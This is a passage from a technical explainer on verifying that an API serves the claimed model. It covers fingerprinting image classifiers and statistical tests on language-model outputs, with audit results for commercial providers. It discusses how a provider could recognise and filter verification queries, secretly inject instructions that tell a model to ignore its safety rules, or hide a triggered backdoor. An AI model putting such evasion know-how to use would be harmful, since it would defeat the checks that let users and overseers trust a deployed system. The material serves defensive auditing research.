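Now choose a distribution T of modified models, and let s(x) be the probability that the label of input x changes under a model drawn from T. The average of s(x) over fingerprints is their flip rate, and the average over ordinary inputs is theirs. Call the difference between these two averages Δ. The theorem is

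TV(F, G) ≥ |Δ|, and so BA ≥ (1 + |Δ|)/2 for the best rule.

Hoque and colleagues derive this from a general property of total variation distance, but a direct proof is short. There are only finitely many digital images of a given size, so the difference in flip rates is a sum over images:

Δ = Σ s(x) [F(x) − G(x)].

Let A be the set of images that are more likely under F than under G. Outside A every term is zero or negative, so dropping those terms can't make the sum smaller. Inside A every bracket is positive and s(x) is at most 1, so replacing s(x) with 1 can't make the sum smaller either. This leaves

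Δ ≤ F(A) − G(A) ≤ TV(F, G).

Exchanging F and G gives the same limit for −Δ, which completes the proof. The proof holds for any kind of model and any method of producing the fingerprints.

In the study's pooled results, IBSF fingerprints changed labels 45.8% of the time and ordinary inputs 7.1% of the time, a gap of 0.387. The best rule for telling the two apart therefore has a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + 0.387)/2, or 69.3%. For Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting, the gap is 0.059 and the minimum is 52.9%, barely better than random guessing. The minimum is 56.9% for MiSentry, 61.1% for PublicCheck and 71.1% for SDBF.

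These minimums come from an average over six kinds of tampering, but the theorem holds for any choice of T, including a single kind, so the kind with the largest gap gives the highest minimum. With backdoors alone, the gap for IBSF is 0.698 and its minimum rises to 84.9%. The minimum for sensitive samples rises to 62.1%.

A fingerprint can be easy to recognise even when the gap is small. Stamping a small logo in the corner of every test photograph might hardly affect the flip rate, but it would make the photographs easy to spot. The theorem gives a minimum for how well the best possible rule can recognise fingerprints, and actual fingerprints can be much easier to recognise than that.

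### What the experiments found

Hoque and colleagues found that a provider who knew which method the verifier was using could recognise the fingerprints of all five methods well enough to remove their advantage over ordinary inputs. Sensitive samples were among the easiest to recognise despite having the smallest gap. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of what makes fingerprints recognisable comes from how they are made and has little to do with sensitivity. Better design might remove those traces, but it can't remove the recognisable differences that follow from the theorem.

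This contradicts the earlier finding that PublicCheck's pictures are indistinguishable from normal ones. The later study isn't an exact repeat, because it used a modified version of the released code and different classifiers. Still, one method that recognises fingerprints is stronger evidence than several that fail to, so a verifier should assume that a capable provider can recognise PublicCheck's too.

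Hoque and colleagues limit their conclusions to the five methods, three architectures, three datasets and six kinds of tampering they tested, along with close variants. They don't claim that every black-box check is insecure. The outcome also depended on what the provider knew. In the case most favourable to the verifier, the provider had prepared for MiSentry but the verifier used PublicCheck. The verifier then needed 66 queries for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels, compared with 221 using ordinary inputs.

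Keeping the method secret can therefore help, but secrecy protected only some of the methods tested. IBSF, SDBF and sensitive samples resemble one another closely enough that a provider prepared for the other methods still recognised nearly all of their fingerprints. A verifier who relies on secrecy needs a method that differs from the published ones, and loses the protection if the provider learns the method.

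The study may understate the problem because it considered each query by itself, without using when the query arrived or which account sent it. A real provider would have that information.

### The price of staying hidden

The theorem also implies that if a verifier keeps fingerprints within a given distance of ordinary inputs, the fingerprints' flip rate can exceed the ordinary flip rate by at most that distance.

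Suppose the distance cannot exceed 0.05, which limits even the best rule to a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. Ordinary inputs flip 7.1% of the time, so fingerprints can flip at most 12.1% of the time. By the formula for independent queries, a 95% chance of at least one changed label takes at least 24 fingerprints, compared with 41 ordinary inputs. The table repeats the calculation for other distances.

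| Largest distance allowed | Best balanced accuracy | Highest possible flip rate | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.1% | 41 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 12.1% | 24 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 17.1% | 16 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 27.1% | 10 |
| 0.40 | 70% | 47.1% | 5 |

These are the minimum numbers of queries under the theorem, and a real method may need more. Fingerprints were attractive because they cut the number of queries from dozens to five or fewer, but that reduction is possible only at distances where a good rule for telling fingerprints from ordinary queries would be right much more often than a coin toss.

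The saving is even smaller if one account sends the whole check, because the provider can then judge the queries together. The same proof applies if x is a batch of queries and s(x) is the chance that at least one label in the batch changes. For a batch of fingerprints, that chance exceeds the chance for an equally large batch of ordinary inputs by at most the distance between the two kinds of batch.

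For a fixed modified model with an ordinary flip rate of 7.1%, 24 ordinary inputs reveal the tampering 83% of the time. If the distance between a batch of fingerprints and a batch of ordinary inputs may not exceed 0.05, 24 fingerprints can reveal it at most 88% of the time, and reaching 95% takes at least 32 queries. This limit reduces the saving over ordinary inputs from 17 queries to at most 9. Spreading a check over several accounts and days would make it harder for the provider to group the queries, but would also make the check slower and harder to organise.

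### Making fingerprints less conspicuous

Hoque and colleagues tried two ways of hiding fingerprints from a provider who knows the method. The first was to narrow the range that MiSentry already lets them set for the entropy of the model's predictions. They tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, measuring how many fingerprints the provider recognised and how many had their labels changed by 30 modified models.

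The last column of the table gives the estimated number of queries a verifier would need for a 95% chance of at least one useful mismatch. The estimate counts only fingerprints that the provider fails to recognise, and assumes that recognition and label changes are independent.

| Permitted entropy, as percentiles of ordinary inputs | Recognised | Flip rate | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
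| 0–100 | 95.0% | 26.8% | 223 |
| 10–90 (default) | 91.0% | 24.0% | 138 |
| 40–60 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 61 |

Tightening the limit helped the verifier overall, because the drop in recognition more than made up for the lost sensitivity. But even at the tightest setting, the verifier needs more queries than the 41 ordinary inputs that the average flip rate implies. The estimates are probably also too favourable, since in the main experiments the fingerprints that escaped recognition changed labels less often than they would if recognition and label changes were independent.

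The second attempt was a new design, MAZE ("Manifold-Anchored, Zoo-sensitive fingerprints"). Like MiSentry, it adjusts images against a zoo of modified copies of the model, but it adds two restrictions. Each image must produce activity inside the network similar to that of ordinary images, and the gap between its two leading classes must be larger than in the 10% of ordinary images where that gap is smallest.

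The second restriction rules out the inputs that boundary methods look for. The images that MAZE managed to alter had an average flip rate of 7.19%, almost the same as the 7.095% for ordinary inputs. MAZE's rate ranged from 3.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on traffic signs to 13.0% for a MobileNetV3 trained on ImageNet. A 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels would require 216 MAZE fingerprints or 221 ordinary inputs, if the provider recognised none of them.

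However, a provider who knew the design recognised 60.5% of MAZE's output on average. That average understates how often altered images were recognised, because in 26.2% of cases the search found no acceptable change and returned the original photograph. The provider recognised 76.4% of the images that MAZE had altered. If recognition and label changes are independent, only about 1.7% of the altered images would both escape recognition and expose the tampering. A user would need roughly 175 queries for a 95% chance of at least one such mismatch, about four times as many as with ordinary photographs.

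MAZE fingerprints take more work to make than ordinary inputs and work less well against an informed provider. MAZE nearly closed the gap in flip rates, but the provider still recognised most of the altered images, so equal sensitivity isn't enough to conceal a fingerprint.

### Fresh secret fingerprints

A verifier can also use each fingerprint only once, as PublicCheck's design requires, and keep the unused ones secret. The best evidence that new fingerprints still work after old ones leak is the IBSF experiment described earlier, in which the new ones lost only about 10% of their detection rate. Bai and colleagues ran it with a backdoor and an attack that corrupts the answer for a single image, using ties between two classes and between six.

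In a simulated leak of 1,000 fingerprints per class, sensitive samples fared much worse than PublicCheck's fingerprints. A tampered model trained on the leaked fingerprints passed more than 80% of sensitive samples, which left them about as useful as random images. Fewer than 2% of PublicCheck's fingerprints were affected. Wang and colleagues, who ran the simulation, attribute the difference to randomness in how PublicCheck generates its images, whereas sensitive samples follow a pattern that a model can learn.

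These experiments test whether an attacker can alter a model so that it passes future checks, not whether a provider can recognise a fresh fingerprint. Two fingerprints from the same method can lie near different parts of the decision boundary, which protects one if the other leaks, but they can still share traits that mark both as fingerprints. Fresh fingerprints therefore defend well against intruders and replayed answers, but less well against a provider who examines each query.

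Making fresh fingerprints also takes computing time. Giving seven new fingerprints to each of 10,000 customers requires 70,000 images. At the speeds Bai and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a single graphics card would need about three days to make them with IBSF, two weeks with PublicCheck and almost four months with sensitive samples.

### Sending ordinary inputs instead

The remaining option is to replace special inputs with a larger number of ordinary ones. If the checking queries come from the same distribution as normal traffic, the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, and no rule based on the inputs alone can distinguish them better than random guessing.

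Ordinary, unaltered photographs can be enough to identify the model behind an API. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tests this on more than 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, made by modifying 35 standard models in ten ways. The method first records how every candidate model labels a collection of photographs. It then sends one photograph to the API, rules out every candidate whose answer differs, and chooses the next photograph to rule out as many of the rest as possible. It identified many of the models in fewer than three queries.

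Maho and colleagues point out that unaltered images are also less exposed to the provider's defences, such as rejecting inputs close to a decision boundary. But identifying a model among known candidates is easier than detecting an unknown change. When the deployed model isn't on the list, their method measures how similar its answers are to those of each known model and assigns it to the nearest family. That could reveal that a provider has substituted a different network, but not that it has lightly fine-tuned the model, which would stay in the same family.

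Selecting which photographs to send also brings back some of the original problem. If the verifier sends only photographs on which models tend to disagree, the flip rate rises above the ordinary rate, and the theorem applies to the selection just as it does to artificial images. The selection as a whole is unusual, even though each photograph is genuine.

Randomly chosen photographs can detect average tampering with the 41 queries calculated above, but the lightest fine-tuning in the study takes over a thousand. The photographs also have to resemble the service's usual traffic. Pictures from a public test set would stand out at an API whose customers send dashcam footage, even though they are no more sensitive to tampering than the footage.

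A customer who already sends thousands of images a day can avoid both problems by saving some of them with their answers. The owner then runs the saved images through a trusted copy of the original model and compares the labels. The images are ordinary queries, and the check adds no API queries, though the owner must run the copy. Apart from hardware attestation, in which a secure chip signs a record of the running software, this is probably the hardest check for a dishonest provider to single out. The check can still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

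## How does the test change when the model returns sampled text?

A single changed label is strong evidence that an image classifier has been tampered with, but an unmodified language model can word its answer differently each time. The verifier therefore has to test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Four published methods do this for a verifier who has a copy of the original model, or at least a set of its answers.

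### Why unchanged weights give different text

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score ℓ, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) is proportional to exp(ℓ/T).

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 1, and every other token has a negligible probability. At T = 1, the model answers "yes" 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. At T = 0, the server always takes the token with the highest score. Many servers also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

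A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which should make them repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion weights at a temperature of 0. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they reached Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

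The cause is rounding, as with the image classifiers that changed their labels on different processors. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the verifier can't see or control. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token.

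Thinking Machines also wrote software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which made all 1,000 answers identical. But 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds with it instead of 26, so most providers have little reason to use it.

The most common of the 80 answers appeared 78 times, so a verifier who had stored that answer and expected an exact match would have raised a false alarm 92% of the time. Comparing only the first 103 tokens would have reduced this to 0.8%, but a check with 100 prompts like this one would still produce at least one mismatch about 55% of the time.

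The check therefore becomes a statistical test. The verifier assumes that the API and the original model produce answers with the same probabilities, and raises an alarm only if the observed answers would be unlikely under that assumption. The verifier chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, often 5%. At that rate, someone who tests an honest provider every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. The test's power is its probability of detecting a modified model. For a given number of queries, lowering the false-alarm rate reduces power.

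### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the check as a two-sample test, which is a test of whether two sets of data come from the same source. One set is the original model's answers to a list of prompts, and the other is the API's answers to the same prompts.

To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar answers and a low value to dissimilar ones. For one prompt, the discrepancy is

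MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are two answers from the original model, z and z′ are two answers from the API, and E stands for the average over all the answers they might give. (Many textbooks use the square root of this quantity.) The first two terms measure how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the third measures how similar they are to the other source's. If both sources are the same, the terms cancel out.

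For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the kernel equals 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The original model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the API 50% of the time. Two answers from the original match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the API match with probability 0.50, and an answer from the original matches one from the API with probability 0.50 too. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the API also answered "yes" 70% of the time, the discrepancy would be 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.

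The verifier doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate the discrepancy from samples. Suppose ten answers from the original include seven "yes" and ten from the API include three "yes". Within each set, 48 of the 90 ordered pairs of answers match, or 53.3%. Between the sets, 42 of 100 pairs match. The estimate is 0.533 + 0.533 − 2 × 0.42, or about 0.23.

A permutation test checks whether 0.23 is larger than chance would easily explain. If both sets come from the same source, it doesn't matter which set each answer is in. The verifier can therefore pool all 20 answers, split them at random into two new sets of ten, recalculate the estimate, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of splits that give an estimate at least as large as the original. Here it is 17.9%, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would not flag a difference. If the counts had been eight and two, the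 p-value would have been 2.3%, and the test would have flagged a difference.

A verifier who can run the original model freely has a more powerful option, which Gao and colleagues used in their main simulations. They repeatedly drew both sets from the original model to see how large the estimate gets when nothing has changed.

The matching kernel is of little use for longer text, because two 50-token answers are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token, a measure closely related to the Hamming distance. This kernel takes partial similarity into account, but it can miss differences in which tokens occur together. Suppose one model writes "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and another writes "red blue" or "blue red" with equal probability. They never give the same answer, but both write "red" half the time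 in each position, so the discrepancy between them is zero under this kernel.

The main simulations used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each prompt, or 250 API queries per check. The median power was 77.4%, but it varied a lot depending on the model and how it was changed. The table gives some of the results for a 5% false-alarm rate.

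| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Text watermark | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

The watermark in this table is a slight bias in token choice that lets a provider recognise its own text later. It changes the model's answers without changing its weights.

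For Gemma-2 9B, the test detected 8-bit weights at no more than its false-alarm rate, and 4-bit weights at only twice that rate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also reports that whether an audit can detect a 4-bit model depends on the model and the prompt. A clean result therefore means little unless the verifier has measured the test's power for that model.

The test also detected light fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a very low learning rate, and the power was above 50% after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When they replaced a model with one from another family, the power was 100%, compared with about 75% for pairs of similar Llama models. Both of these results came from comparing characters instead of tokens, which makes detection harder.

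### What the 2024 audit found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, covering four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so a test rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They repeated each test on ten samples, and an endpoint failed if at least half of the tests rejected it.

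Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The estimated discrepancy for Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03, as large as the discrepancy between the real Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. An audit with one set of prompts cost at most 93 cents. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

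These results describe services as they were in 2024, and a failed test doesn't show what the provider had changed. A different temperature, a bug in the sampling code, or even the verifier's own set-up could also cause a failure. For example, the standard software for Llama-3.1 added the current date to each prompt, but the providers' token counts showed that their systems didn't. Gao and colleagues therefore left the date out of their own prompts so that they would be comparing answers to the same prompts.

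### Ranking one answer among many

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt ten times, which few ordinary customers do, so a dishonest provider might notice the test. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) requests only one answer per prompt from the API and gets the repeated answers from the local copy.

For each prompt, the verifier generates 100 answers with the local copy and gives all 101 answers a score. If the API runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is just one more draw from the same source. It is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. Its rank, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

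r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Over many prompts, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds for easy and hard prompts alike, because the verifier ranks each API answer only against local answers to the same prompt. The prompts can therefore be ordinary questions that have nothing in common. Zhu and colleagues used real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

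The score is the average log-rank of the tokens. At each position, the original model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. A token ranked first adds ln 1 = 0, the second adds ln 2 = 0.69 and the tenth adds ln 10 = 2.30. An answer whose tokens rank 1, 1, 2 and 10 therefore scores 0.75. The verifier gets the token probabilities needed for this calculation from the local copy, so the API only has to return text.

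To decide whether n ranks are spread evenly, the test sorts them from smallest, r₁, to largest, rₙ, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

It compares each rank with the value it would have if the ranks were evenly spaced. For four prompts, the even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02, well below the threshold of roughly 0.45 for a 5% false-alarm rate. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the threshold. Ranks like these would mean that the API repeatedly returns words to which the original model assigns low probability.

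Evenly distributed ranks don't prove that the models match, because two models can give different answers with the same scores. Shifts can also cancel out if the API's answers rank too high on half of the prompts and too low on the rest.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD, using 100 API queries for each. They report each test's average power across providers that send between 0% and 100% of queries to an altered model. A test that raised the alarm at random 5% of the time would have an average power of 0.05.

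| Altered model | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test did better on 4-bit weights, though for Llama the difference was small. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit weights. The comparison may be a little unfair to MMD, which had only 100 queries instead of the 250 its designers used.

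Both tests detected larger changes more easily. When the provider secretly added instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 and MMD between 0.75 and 0.82. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 500 examples with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The rank test detected this within the first pass through the examples and scored higher than MMD throughout. It also scored higher when the provider replaced the model with a different one.

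They then checked for false alarms by running the same models on two types of graphics card. MMD raised the alarm in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%, although both had a nominal rate of 5%. Hugging Face's API for Mistral 7B caused a larger error. It left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one place to the left. MMD compared the answers position by position, so it raised the alarm in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MMD's rate fell to 21%. The missing space didn't affect the rank test, which raised the alarm in 19% of trials.

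### Prompts built to react

Both tests so far use prompts that are no more sensitive to tampering than others, so they need a hundred or more queries. The group that developed the IBSF and SDBF fingerprints for image classifiers has also built sensitive prompts for language models.

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea as Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting but avoids calculating the full gradient, which takes a lot of computation in a large language model. Instead, it adjusts the prompt to maximise the magnitude of the vector entering the last layer because, as in SDBF, larger values there amplify the effect of changes to the weights. On Llama-3 8B, this took about five minutes per prompt with two graphics cards, compared with 17 minutes for the full gradient.

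For each finished prompt, the owner stores the original model's 50 most likely first tokens for the reply. The verifier later sends the prompt once and reports tampering if the first token of the reply isn't on the list. An honest provider that samples from the top 50 tokens or fewer can't cause a false alarm, however randomly it samples. The test can detect a changed model if the tampering has moved other tokens into that model's top 50.

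The method depends on knowing how widely the provider samples. When Bai and colleagues let an untouched model choose from its top 100 tokens, a single prompt raised a false alarm 11.2% of the time. They report only 2.8% for five prompts, which is inconsistent with their rule that an alarm on any one of the five counts as detecting tampering. Under that rule the rate can't be lower than 11.2%, because the first prompt is chosen at random and would raise a false alarm that often on its own. If the prompts were independent, the rate would be about 45%.

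The second method, RESF, also allows for changes in temperature. Hu and colleagues look for prompts to which the original model gives a nearly certain first token, but where a small change in the weights would quickly make it less certain. They maximise

J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x),

where H is the entropy of the probabilities for the first token, ∇H is its gradient with respect to the weights, and λ sets how much certainty matters. RESF avoids the exact ties that boundary methods look for. With two possible tokens, entropy is highest at a tie, so its gradient there is zero. For a given strength of activity in the last layer, the gradient is longest when one token has a probability of about 82%, and the second term pushes the prompt further towards certainty.

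Hu and colleagues offer a proof that low entropy keeps false alarms rare, but their bound is wrong. They claim that the chance of sampling any token other than the most likely one is at most the entropy, H, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, H is 0.69, and for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the bound is 6.4%, but the true chance is 50%. The proof assumes that, for a given entropy, this chance is highest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over all the other tokens, but that is when it is lowest. A correct bound is 1 − e^(−H), which gives exactly 50% here. It also shrinks as H falls, so the reason for preferring low entropy still stands.

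Text is harder to adjust than an image because tokens can't be changed by small amounts. RESF first treats the prompt as a list of numbers that can change smoothly, then replaces them with real tokens chosen to preserve the prompt's sensitivity to changes in the model.

The verifier sends each RESF prompt up to 100 times and looks at the first token of every reply. There are two reasons to raise the alarm:

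- A token that the owner didn't record appears too early. If such tokens should turn up once in 1,000 replies, seeing one within the first 11 is suspicious, because chance alone would produce it only about 1% of the time.
- After at least 30 replies, the counts of the recorded tokens don't fit the original probabilities at any temperature. If the original probabilities are 60% for "yes", 30% for "sure" and 10% for "no", halving the temperature changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature puts "sure" ahead of "yes", so if "sure" is clearly more common, something else has changed.

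The table compares how often a single prompt from each method detected tampering. An ESF prompt takes one query, whereas an RESF prompt may take 100.

| Change | ESF, Qwen2.5 7B | RESF, Qwen2.5 7B | ESF, Llama-3 8B | RESF, Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 97.8% | 80.3% | 100% | 81.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56.2% | 37.1% | 80.0% | 39.5% |
| 4-bit weights | 73.0% | 80.3% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
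| 8-bit weights | 43.4% | 72.7% | 53.6% | 37.9% |

ESF did better than RESF in six of the eight comparisons, with far fewer queries. The extra queries in RESF mainly protect against false alarms. On untouched models, a single RESF prompt gave a false alarm between 0.2% and 1.5% of the time. The rate was only 2.1% in a test at temperature 1.0 instead of the 0.7 used for recording.

With five prompts, the reported detection rates are at least 99.2% for ESF and 96.4% for RESF. But RESF's false-alarm rate on the smallest model also fell, from 1.5% with one prompt to 0.5% with five, which can't happen if an alarm on any one prompt is enough to flag the model. The single-prompt rates are therefore safer to rely on until other researchers have repeated the tests.

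The sensitive prompts are also easy to recognise. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and a value of 20 means the average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary 20-token instructions had a perplexity of about 20, RESF prompts averaged 5,729, and ESF prompts averaged more than five million. A provider could filter out this gibberish without knowing anything about fingerprints.

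Bai and colleagues reduced the average perplexity to 66 by keeping each prompt close in meaning to a natural one, but the detection rate for a single prompt fell to 27.6%. Hiding the adjusted tokens inside a longer natural text reduced the perplexity to 43, and a similar approach reduced it to 32 for RESF. These values are much closer to normal, but a prompt that passes a perplexity filter may still fail other filters, as the image fingerprints showed.

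### Choosing between the four

All four methods can work with an API that returns only text. They differ mainly in what the verifier needs from the original model and how small a change they can detect.

| Method | Needed from the original model | API queries in the tests | Small changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Sample answers | 250 | 42 steps of fine-tuning; 8-bit weights on some models |
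| Rank test | A running copy, for 100 answers per prompt | 100 | LoRA on 500 examples; 4-bit weights |
| ESF | The weights, to make prompts | 1 per prompt | 8-bit weights; LoRA on 5,000 examples |
| RESF | The weights, to make prompts | Up to 100 per prompt | 8-bit weights; 10 steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data |

An owner who fears an intruder or a careless provider can use ESF or RESF, since neither the intruder nor the provider is likely to filter the queries. The rank test is safer against a dishonest provider because its prompts look like normal traffic, but it will probably miss 8-bit weights. Model Equality Testing is the only one of the four that doesn't need the weights, so a customer can also use it to compare an API's current answers with its past ones.

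None of these methods fully deals with providers who run the right model with different settings. Honest providers choose different temperatures, cut-offs and default instructions, and some apply penalties that reduce repetition. Many don't document these choices. A verifier who wants few false alarms has to set the threshold high enough to allow for all these settings, which makes real tampering harder to detect.

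*API-TAIL* measured this effect by setting the thresholds for several tests with the same 16 to 18 legitimate configurations, then simulating a provider that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test never detected the substitution. The paper's own method detected it 33% of the time for one model and 89% for another. That method estimates a single temperature from the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers that would still be very unlikely under the original model at that temperature. The paper proposed the method that did best in its comparison, and other tests might do better against a provider that replaces every answer.

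The choice of configurations also affects the results. When the team left out the repetition penalties, API-TAIL flagged an endpoint run by the model's own developer in 27% of audits. Including them reduced the rate to 3.5%. Another provider, which openly adds its own instructions to every prompt, still failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Its weights may be unchanged, but customers who want the model's normal behaviour may still care about the difference.

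## How can a user without the original model notice a change?

A customer with no copy of the weights can compare the API's current answers with answers stored earlier, or compare a reseller's answers with the official endpoint's.

Stored answers can reveal a change, but not whether the model was the right one at the start. If a reseller has served the same cheaper model since the first day, every later check will pass. A comparison with the official endpoint can expose that reseller if the official endpoint serves the advertised model and both endpoints use the same settings. Zhang and colleagues, who audited resellers of well-known models, warn that an endpoint that passes during one period may behave differently later.

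### Tracking log-probabilities

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 1% becomes −4.61. The customer can read these numbers directly if the API returns log-probabilities, but has to estimate them by counting sampled answers if it returns only text.

Suppose a change to the weights lowers the probability of "yes" from 60% to 58% and raises that of "no" from 40% to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this from sampled text, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the user would need about 9,500 answers from before the change and 9,500 from after it. If the API returned log-probabilities, and these never varied between identical requests to an unchanged model, the user could detect the change from a single new reply, because the log-probability of "yes" would fall from −0.51 to −0.54.

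In practice, log-probabilities vary even when the prompt stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw each token's log-probability fluctuate around an average. The variation comes from the rounding differences described in the previous section and from requests reaching different processors. Random sampling isn't the cause, because the model computes the log-probabilities before it draws a token.

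The method treats each log-probability as a noisy measurement and averages several of them:

1. Send "x" N times in each of two periods, asking for one token of output and the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. For each token i, calculate the average log-probability in the first period, aᵢ, and in the second, bᵢ.
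4. Average the differences over all n tokens: S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|)/n.

In the example above, S is about 0.04. A permutation test, like the one in Model Equality Testing, estimates how often noise alone would produce a value that large.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, pruning it or adding random noise to its weights, in amounts from tiny to severe. The fine-tuning runs for 1 to 512 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using one real conversation. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and mixed their test queries with other traffic to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

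The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that its statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The third column shows the smallest share of pruned weights at which the AUC was still at least 0.9.

| Method | AUC over all changes | Smallest pruning detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
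| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, even with a prompt unrelated to the training data. Fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights, and therefore its answers to unrelated prompts. LoRA fine-tuning was much harder to detect. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

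The overall lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so the clearer advantage is cost. The $0.14 covers one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Each benchmark test used ten replies from each period, so collecting a full set after a change would take ten hours at that rate.

The main obstacle is that most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for those sent to its own API.

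### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Hourly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the monitoring would almost certainly have missed a single step of fine-tuning.

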